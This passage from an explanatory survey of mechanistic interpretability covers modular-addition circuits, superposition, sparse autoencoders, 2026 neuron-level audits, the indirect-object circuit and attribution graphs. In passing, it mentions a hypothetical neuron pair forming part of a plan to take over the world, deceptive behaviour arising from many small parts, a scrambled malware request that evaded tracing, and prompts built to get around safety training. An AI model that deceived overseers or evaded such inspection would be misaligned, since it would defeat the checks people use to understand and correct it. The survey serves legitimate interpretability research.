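Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention and found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, as students do in a first calculus course. Write s for the angle of the sum a + b and z for the angle of the candidate c. Each neuron has its own offset φ. It takes the cosine of s/2 + φ, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and passes the result on through a weight proportional to cos(z + 2φ). The product is the height of one rectangle. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spaced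 offsets, the total area would be exactly (2/3)cos(s − z), which is the clock's score multiplied by a constant. (The pizza's extra factor multiplies every rectangle equally.)

In their main network, the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5%. The upper bound they could prove on this error without running every input was much larger, between 48 and 70%. A bound below 100% still shows that the explanation carries real information, but most of the gap between 5% and 70% is accuracy they could measure but not explain. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. In 78 of those 100, the offsets also closely followed the predicted doubling at every key frequency.

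They also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the full scores of this supposed pizza network, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles at doubled frequencies in their own network but judged that these played no significant role in its final answers. This second signal turned out to matter to the behavior of the network as a whole, because it helps on pairs that are nearly opposite, which is exactly where the pizza algorithm is weak.

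This makes the line between clock and pizza less clear. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each neuron is active only when the answer is in a group of candidates close together on the neuron's circle. Each frequency narrows the choice differently, and together they leave one candidate. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, over a wide range of p.

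Their account is simpler because it leaves out how the weights produce the activations. It may be enough for someone who wants to know which kinds of network can learn the task, but predicting which inputs a particular network is most likely to get wrong still requires finding out whether it averages points or adds angles.

### Why this network could be explained

Several features of the task made the network easier to understand. Researchers could record every activation on all 12,769 inputs, so they could check whether a pattern held for every one. They also knew the relevant mathematics, since Fourier analysis is a natural tool for anything that repeats in a cycle. For most of the tasks a language model performs, nobody has an independent theory of how they could be done. The experiment was also quick to repeat. Yip and colleagues trained each of their networks in about 12 minutes on one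 graphics card.

The network also had to learn only one task, which a short rule covers completely. Over thousands of training passes, weight decay could then remove whatever didn't serve that rule. One procedure is never enough for a language model, which must also store facts like Lillicrap and Kording's about balloons. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that a single circuit solves, and that larger models use many more circuits for harder tasks.

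Most of the neurons in this transformer responded mainly to one frequency each, so it made sense to describe them one at a time. Whether that works in larger networks depends on what their individual neurons respond to.

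## What single neurons respond to, from the cat-and-car neuron to the audits of 2026

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, was highly active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as an example of a polysemantic neuron in *Zoom In*, an introduction to the study of circuits, and it became the most famous one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, in the image classifier ResNet50, that was highly active for lipstick and wild boars.

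Such neurons make it hard to explain a network by listing what each neuron does. If the cat-and-car neuron is active, we can't tell from that alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car. It is also odd that training produces such a neuron, since cats and cars seem to have little in common.

### The superposition hypothesis

The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent far more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap.

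Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but later layers need information about three features, A, B and C. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane. (To keep the example simple, these neurons can have negative activations.) The network gives each feature its own direction from the origin, 120° from the other two. The activations are (1, 0) when only A is present, (−0.5, 0.87) when only B is, and (−0.5, −0.87) when only C is.

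To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's coordinates and adds the products. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A. For B it gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and for C it also gives −0.5. These two values are interference, because B and C are absent and should be zero. The interference is negative here, so the ordinary rule that replaces negative sums with zero removes it. The table gives the values after that step.

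| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can distinguish the three features when they occur one at a time. When two occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare. If each feature is independently present in half of all inputs, half of all inputs contain at least two features. If each is present in 1% of inputs, only about one input in 3,400 does.

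Packing in more features increases the interference. Scott Alexander's lay introduction, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, gives an example of five concepts in two neurons, where a network that detects "dog" and "heart" at the same time might mistake them for "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72° apart and interfere by 0.31, the same number as on the five-hour clock in the modular addition example. This interference is positive, so replacing negative sums with zero doesn't remove it. Large layers have more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

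In the three-feature example, neuron 1 has the same activation for B and C, so both neurons are needed to tell them apart. Someone who looked at the neurons one at a time would call them polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated things from the explanations for it. Another possible explanation is that the features are not aligned with individual neurons. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, with the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These patterns are perpendicular, so they do not interfere, yet each neuron responds to both features.

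Such a rotation makes no difference in the residual stream, whose individual numbers have no special status. It matters in a layer of neurons because the network applies a rule, such as replacing negatives with zero, to each neuron separately. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that this makes networks more likely to line up features with single neurons but doesn't eliminate polysemantic neurons.

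Evidence from language models before 2026 was mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a feature of the text from a few neurons, varying how many each classifier could use. They found features in early layers that needed a combination of neurons, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed to be dedicated to a single feature.

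### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, the features have to be separated before anyone can study them. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts the activations of a layer, x, into a much longer list of feature values, f, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training lowers the sum of two terms:

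‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The rebuilt activations are x̂, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes the feature values, which are never negative, and pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

For the two-neuron layer above, a suitable autoencoder has one feature for each of A, B and C. Given the activations (−0.5, 0.87), it sets B to 1 and the others to 0, and it rebuilds the activations exactly. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that reads off features as described above then sets A and B to 0.5 each and rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), which is only half of the real activations.

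Researchers at Anthropic first used the method to split a layer of 512 neurons into over 4,000 features, and later to extract roughly 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026). Many of these features are much easier to describe than the neurons. Researchers have also linked them into circuits, which the next section covers.

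The reconstruction error is a serious drawback because the missing part of the activations may affect what the model does. Researchers can measure this effect by replacing the real layer with the approximation. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse approximations of neuron layers fail to reproduce the originals faithfully and significantly raise the model's loss. Dean Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, quotes Olah's warning that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

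### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the early evidence. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that had relied on sparse autoencoders. In an earlier post, *understanding and steering llama 3*, Goodfire called them the most successful tools of their kind so far. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study most neurons directly, without a second network to separate their features.

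He began with the cat-and-car neuron, asking what a cat's face and the front of a car might have in common, and saw that both contain a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because it is easy to think of something that any two objects share. Unlike "cats and cars", "V shape" also predicts which other pictures will activate the neuron.

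Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. We still can't tell from the neuron's activation alone which of the two is in the picture, but they no longer look like an arbitrary pair. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

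*Zoom In* also presented a circuit as evidence of superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything there. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This removes a well-known example of superposition in vision models, but it doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere.

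Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones, each of which can lead to more. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

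The two hypotheses make different predictions about a network with too few neurons. Under superposition, it should put unrelated things on the same neuron if they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, its neurons should cover broader categories. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with newer architectural features that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found that a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In a version with the same size and training data as the original, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

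This is good evidence that poor architecture caused much of the confusion in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about neural networks in general, partly because "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, another early image classifier. Explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than those based on principal components, which are patterns across many neurons that account for most of the variation in the activations. A newer architecture might also make AlexNet clearer, but Cammarata's results on InceptionV1 can't show whether it would.

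### Counting neurons in language models

The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's "neuron poles" do one main job, though many of these also respond weakly to a few related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole is one of the two ends of a neuron's range. The simple neurons described so far never go below zero, but those in many recent language models can. Each of these computes two weighted sums. The first, called the gate, goes through a rule that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero. The neuron then multiplies the result by the second sum, which can be positive or negative. If the gate's sum is 4, for example, the rule gives 3.93. A second sum of 2 then makes the activation 7.9, and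 a second sum of −2 makes it −7.9. If the gate's sum is −4, the rule gives −0.07, and the activation stays near zero with either second sum.

A neuron's two poles can respond to different things. A neuron could be strongly positive on legal texts and strongly negative on recipes, and each pole would count as responding to one thing. Counting the poles separately makes sense because later layers can tell a positive activation from a negative one, but it means the 90% is not the share of neurons that respond to only one thing.

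The figure also depends on how strong an activation has to be before it counts. Cammarata's example is a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic*. Its weaker activations include stories about other voyages, and steam engines and other technology of the period. A strict judge might call these separate topics. When he considered only strong activations in the sets he had studied most closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small. He warns against treating any one score as precise.

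Many reports compare the 90% with a figure from 2023. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, researchers had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how active that neuron would be on each token. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable.

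These two figures come from different models, and one counts whole neurons while the other counts poles. They also use different standards. In 2023, a description had to predict activations well, so a neuron with one clear job would fail if GPT-4 described it badly. The Qwen audit counted only how many jobs a pole seemed to have. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it.

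Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and, with the help of current AI tools, judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports.

| Date | Model | What researchers counted | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | The description predicts activations well | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
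| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so its neurons can't have become cleaner. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The rise must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too lenient and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks from their parts, as a later section describes. The standard matters for cases like the "do it yourself" neuron. Cammarata treats it as a single neuron with related offshoots, but someone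 who knows only that it detects "iy" wouldn't expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

Cammarata argues that the exact number of meanings matters less than why they share a neuron. If they are related, a researcher who has found one has a good chance of working out the others. For example, one neuron in a frontier language model mostly responded to "pr" but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. He concludes that researchers often call a neuron polysemantic only because nobody has found the right explanation yet.

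That is sometimes true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because whenever a neuron appears to mix unrelated things, one can reply that the connection hasn't been found yet. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe much the same neurons as polysemantic and consider them widespread in language models. Their method sorts the texts that activate a neuron into several groups, describes each group, and checks the descriptions against the neuron's activations. These descriptions match the activations much more closely than a single description does. Cammarata accepts that some neurons have two or three meanings but thinks those meanings belong together, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

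### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), avoids some of this problem by testing how well descriptions predict what neurons do. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and runs only some experts on each token.

They first tested how much weak activations matter. On each run of the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 before, this rise would mean the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 6% lower. The result supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. It doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are useless, because the weakest neurons differ from one text to the next.

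However, the test is not strong evidence against superposition. In the three-feature example above, the activations for B are (−0.5, 0.87). If we remove the weaker activation, −0.5, the next layer still computes 0.75 for B and zero for the other two features. So a network can store overlapping features and still lose little when we remove its weakest activations.

Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's strong activations by role, based on which earlier components cause them and how later ones use them. They call each role a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their appendix includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

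Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** Another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, where the neuron was strongly active. Removing the neuron damages the model's predictions, and the estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
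- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, because it takes little insight to distinguish a passage that activates a Colorado neuron from a random one. It would be harder to say whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The writing test is more impressive, because the passages were new and a wrong description probably wouldn't have produced such strong activations. But it only confirms that the neuron responds to what the description mentions, and is a poor way to find out whether it responds to anything else.

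In a related objection, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), points out that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used. Interpretability research is supposed to help people anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post asks for tests on gibberish, on random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

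### What a neuron adds to the model

Most of these studies have described neurons mainly by the texts that activate them. Researchers can also describe a neuron by its effect on the rest of the model. In a transformer, each neuron has a fixed list of outgoing weights. The model multiplies this list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The neuron therefore always pushes the stream in the same direction, or in the opposite direction if its activation is negative.

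In late November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is strongly active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which links two topics that otherwise look unrelated. An automatically written description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

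The "John" neuron is polysemantic in its inputs, but its output is quite simple. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can interpret neurons in different layers in similar terms. These findings agree with those of a different group, Goodfire, which used a different method and concluded that single neurons are more useful units than many researchers had assumed.

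Shone and Dunlap counted only the concepts that a neuron adds at once in a particular text, so their finding about unrelated concepts doesn't rule out a neuron that helps with one concept in one text and another concept elsewhere. Later layers would then have to use the rest of the stream to distinguish the two.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text and to steer the model's behaviour. They chose the neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. At detection, the neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At steering, the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods. So a good description of a neuron can be enough to control some of the model's behaviour, even though a trained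 classifier often has information that the chosen neurons lack.

### Neurons in combination

Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave out how the neurons work together. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda objects that people may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might seem harmless, but together with a neuron for socks it could be part of a plan to take over the world.

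Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain what a network does, because later neurons can combine the same activations in different ways. Suppose one neuron has activation 1 when a pointed object is present, another has activation 1 when socks are present, and both are otherwise zero. A neuron in the next layer adds the two activations, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero, so it is active only when both are present. If it subtracted nothing, it would be active when either was present. The descriptions of the first two neurons are the same in both cases, and only the amount subtracted differs. There are also too many combinations to check one by one. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and many behaviours probably involve more than two neurons.

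Cammarata expects this to get easier as researchers describe more of a network, because each neuron they understand limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing. He compares this to a crossword, where each answer provides letters for others. He also doubts that there is a single neuron or feature for something like deception. He expects deceptive behaviour to come from many smaller parts, which researchers will discover only by studying the network. This is plausible. His broader claim, which he calls highly speculative, is that studying the network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

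Shone and Dunlap's work on facts offers some support for both views. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores the fact. However, these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so someone who examined them could see the connection but would still have to work out how their contributions add up to the model's answer.

The tests of Goodfire's descriptions have the same limit. The 73% in the simulation test is the share of damage repaired after removing an individual neuron, while the rest of the model worked normally. Nanda and colleagues' test on the modular addition network was much stronger because it replaced 433 neurons with formulas at once, and small errors in many descriptions can add up or reinforce each other. For large language models, researchers have mostly attempted the more modest task of tracing which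 parts of the model produce one chosen behaviour.

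## Tracing one behaviour through a language model

Describing a circuit means accounting for many parts at once, so it tests whether we can understand a behaviour from its parts better than describing one neuron does. The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how this model continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is Mary, the indirect object.

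GPT-2 small is good at this. A language model gives every token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the other name on average, and it scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues used this score difference to measure how well the model, or any part of it, does the task.

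### A circuit for choosing a name

A model can complete these sentences by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that roughly carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven kinds.

| Kind of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
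| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to find the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | Draw on the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
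| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it had sent in the second run. If the score difference fell sharply, that head had supplied information about which name was right.

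Three heads in the later layers, called name movers, caused a large fall. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the right name, which suggested that they copy it. To check, Wang and colleagues applied these heads' copying weights to many names. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers draw on Mary rather than John. Patching showed that four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, are responsible. These mostly draw on the second "John" but supply the position of the first, so they must get that position from even earlier heads. The researchers replaced the output of those even earlier heads with their output on sentences where the position was different. This had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When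 they changed the name but kept its position, the effect was under 8%. The even earlier heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

This is a much better explanation than Jonas and Kording got by disabling transistors, because Wang and colleagues followed each ablation with a test of what the head does. They also used the explanation to predict a weakness. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

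When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over the copying. They guess that the model learned this from dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research confirmed that models partly repair themselves after an ablation, by an amount that varies between inputs. An ablation therefore measures how the rest of the model responds as well as what the removed part contributed. Someone who had only removed the name movers and looked at the output would have concluded that they hardly matter.

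### What 87% faithful means

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average still contains the information that a name comes next, but not which name. The circuit kept 87% of the model's score difference. However, the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism, because the model also needs its neuron layers. The researchers left these layers intact in this test, and the model could not do the task when they removed every neuron layer after the first.

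They also set a harder test, which they call completeness. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should affect both equally. This was roughly true when they removed random heads or all heads of one kind. But when they searched for the removals that would make the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model's score than the 26 heads did, although it was clearly less complete, so a worse explanation can score higher on faithfulness.

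The 87% also depends on how the circuit is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that the circuit specifies connections between heads, while the original test removed whole heads. When they instead removed the connections outside the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score was also higher for sentences where the repeated name comes first, and it rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages.

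The order of the arithmetic also affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100% by the original method, which averages before dividing. Dividing first gives 75% on one sentence and 300% on the other, an average of 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found this kind of variation in the real circuit, which matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. On a few sentences, it scored tens of thousands of percent.

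Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what a circuit has to compute, not that circuits are meaningless. Replacing activations with zero also destroys the information that a name comes next, so a faithful circuit has to include the heads that work this out. Replacing them with averages preserves that information, so the circuit doesn't need those heads. The paper illustrates this with tiny transformers compiled directly from a program, for which the right circuit is known. Earlier researchers had found that three automatic methods failed to recover it fully, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it.

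The size of a circuit depends on how faithful it has to be, and the last few percent of faithfulness can require most of its connections. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that 512 connections were enough for 70% faithfulness on the same task in a standard model. Reaching 90% took 4,000 connections, and 95% took 16,000. A second model, trained to withstand misleading inputs, needed only 2,000 for 95%.

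### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues treated each head as a single part and did not explain what the neurons contribute. Anthropic's attribution graphs do nearly the reverse. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

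They first train a substitute for the neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the neuron layers from their input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

The replacement model, which has these features in place of the original model's neurons, is an imperfect copy. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence. The average reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

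To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy. Wherever the features' output differs from that of the real neurons, they add the difference back in as an "error node". They also make each attention head draw on the same positions, with the same strengths, as in the original. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what causes them, so the explanation is informative only if they are small.

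The attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the output. Each connection's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight. The strengths of the connections into a feature add up to the total that determines its activation. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

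One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model both works out that Dallas is in Texas and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together promote "Austin", as does a shortcut from Dallas that skips Texas.

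The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced the capital of California.

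Other predictions were less exact. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows one route that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. In broader tests, the graphs predicted the effects of changing a feature fairly well one layer later but much worse many layers later, because the errors compound.

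Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes. Even in these examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Many failures involve attention. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model drew on that word. It probably did so because the word followed the earlier "Aunt", a pattern that induction heads detect. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945 but does not show how the model recognised the right year.

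The error nodes can also hide the whole mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so they could not find out how the model detected that the request was harmful. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

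Each graph covers a single prompt, and its findings are hard to generalise to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features were too specific, and larger replacement models produced even more specific ones. Other researchers can check the method on their own models. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides a free software library for the method, which has been tested on models with up to 14 billion weights.

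### Sparser networks and larger structures

Engineers can also train a model to be easier to trace from the start, instead of building a clearer copy of a finished one. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to zero. Each node then has only a few connections, which leaves far fewer routes to follow. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

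One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another detects whether they are single or double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still worked after researchers removed the rest of the model, while removing the circuit made the model fail at the task.

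This is closer to a complete explanation than anything in the Haiku graphs, but nobody would use the network it explains for ordinary work. Sparse models take far more computation to train than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their results show that a transformer can do some tasks with a simple circuit, though an ordinary model may still use a complicated one for the same task.

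Tracing behaviours one at a time can also miss structure that many of them share. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that specialised processes exchange information through a common space. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took up this idea in a July 2026 paper that describes organisation above the level of single circuits. If many circuits pass information through a shared space, tracing one behaviour will show which information in that space the behaviour depends on, but not what else depends on it.

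### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

A small circuit is usually easier to understand than a large one, so researchers look for the smallest that is still faithful. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> subsets, far too many to test. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2024 that finding a minimal circuit is computationally hard in the worst case, so an efficient method that works for every model is unlikely to exist. Many versions of the problem remain hard even when an approximate answer is good enough.

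Some networks may be easier than the worst case, and researchers can also settle for a weaker standard than the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four standards with a toy network. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Node 1 outputs b, and nodes 2 and 3 both output a. Nodes 4 and 5 both output 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and node 6 always outputs 0. The network's final output is 1 if an odd number of its nodes output 1. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel out, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the final output always equals b.

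| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
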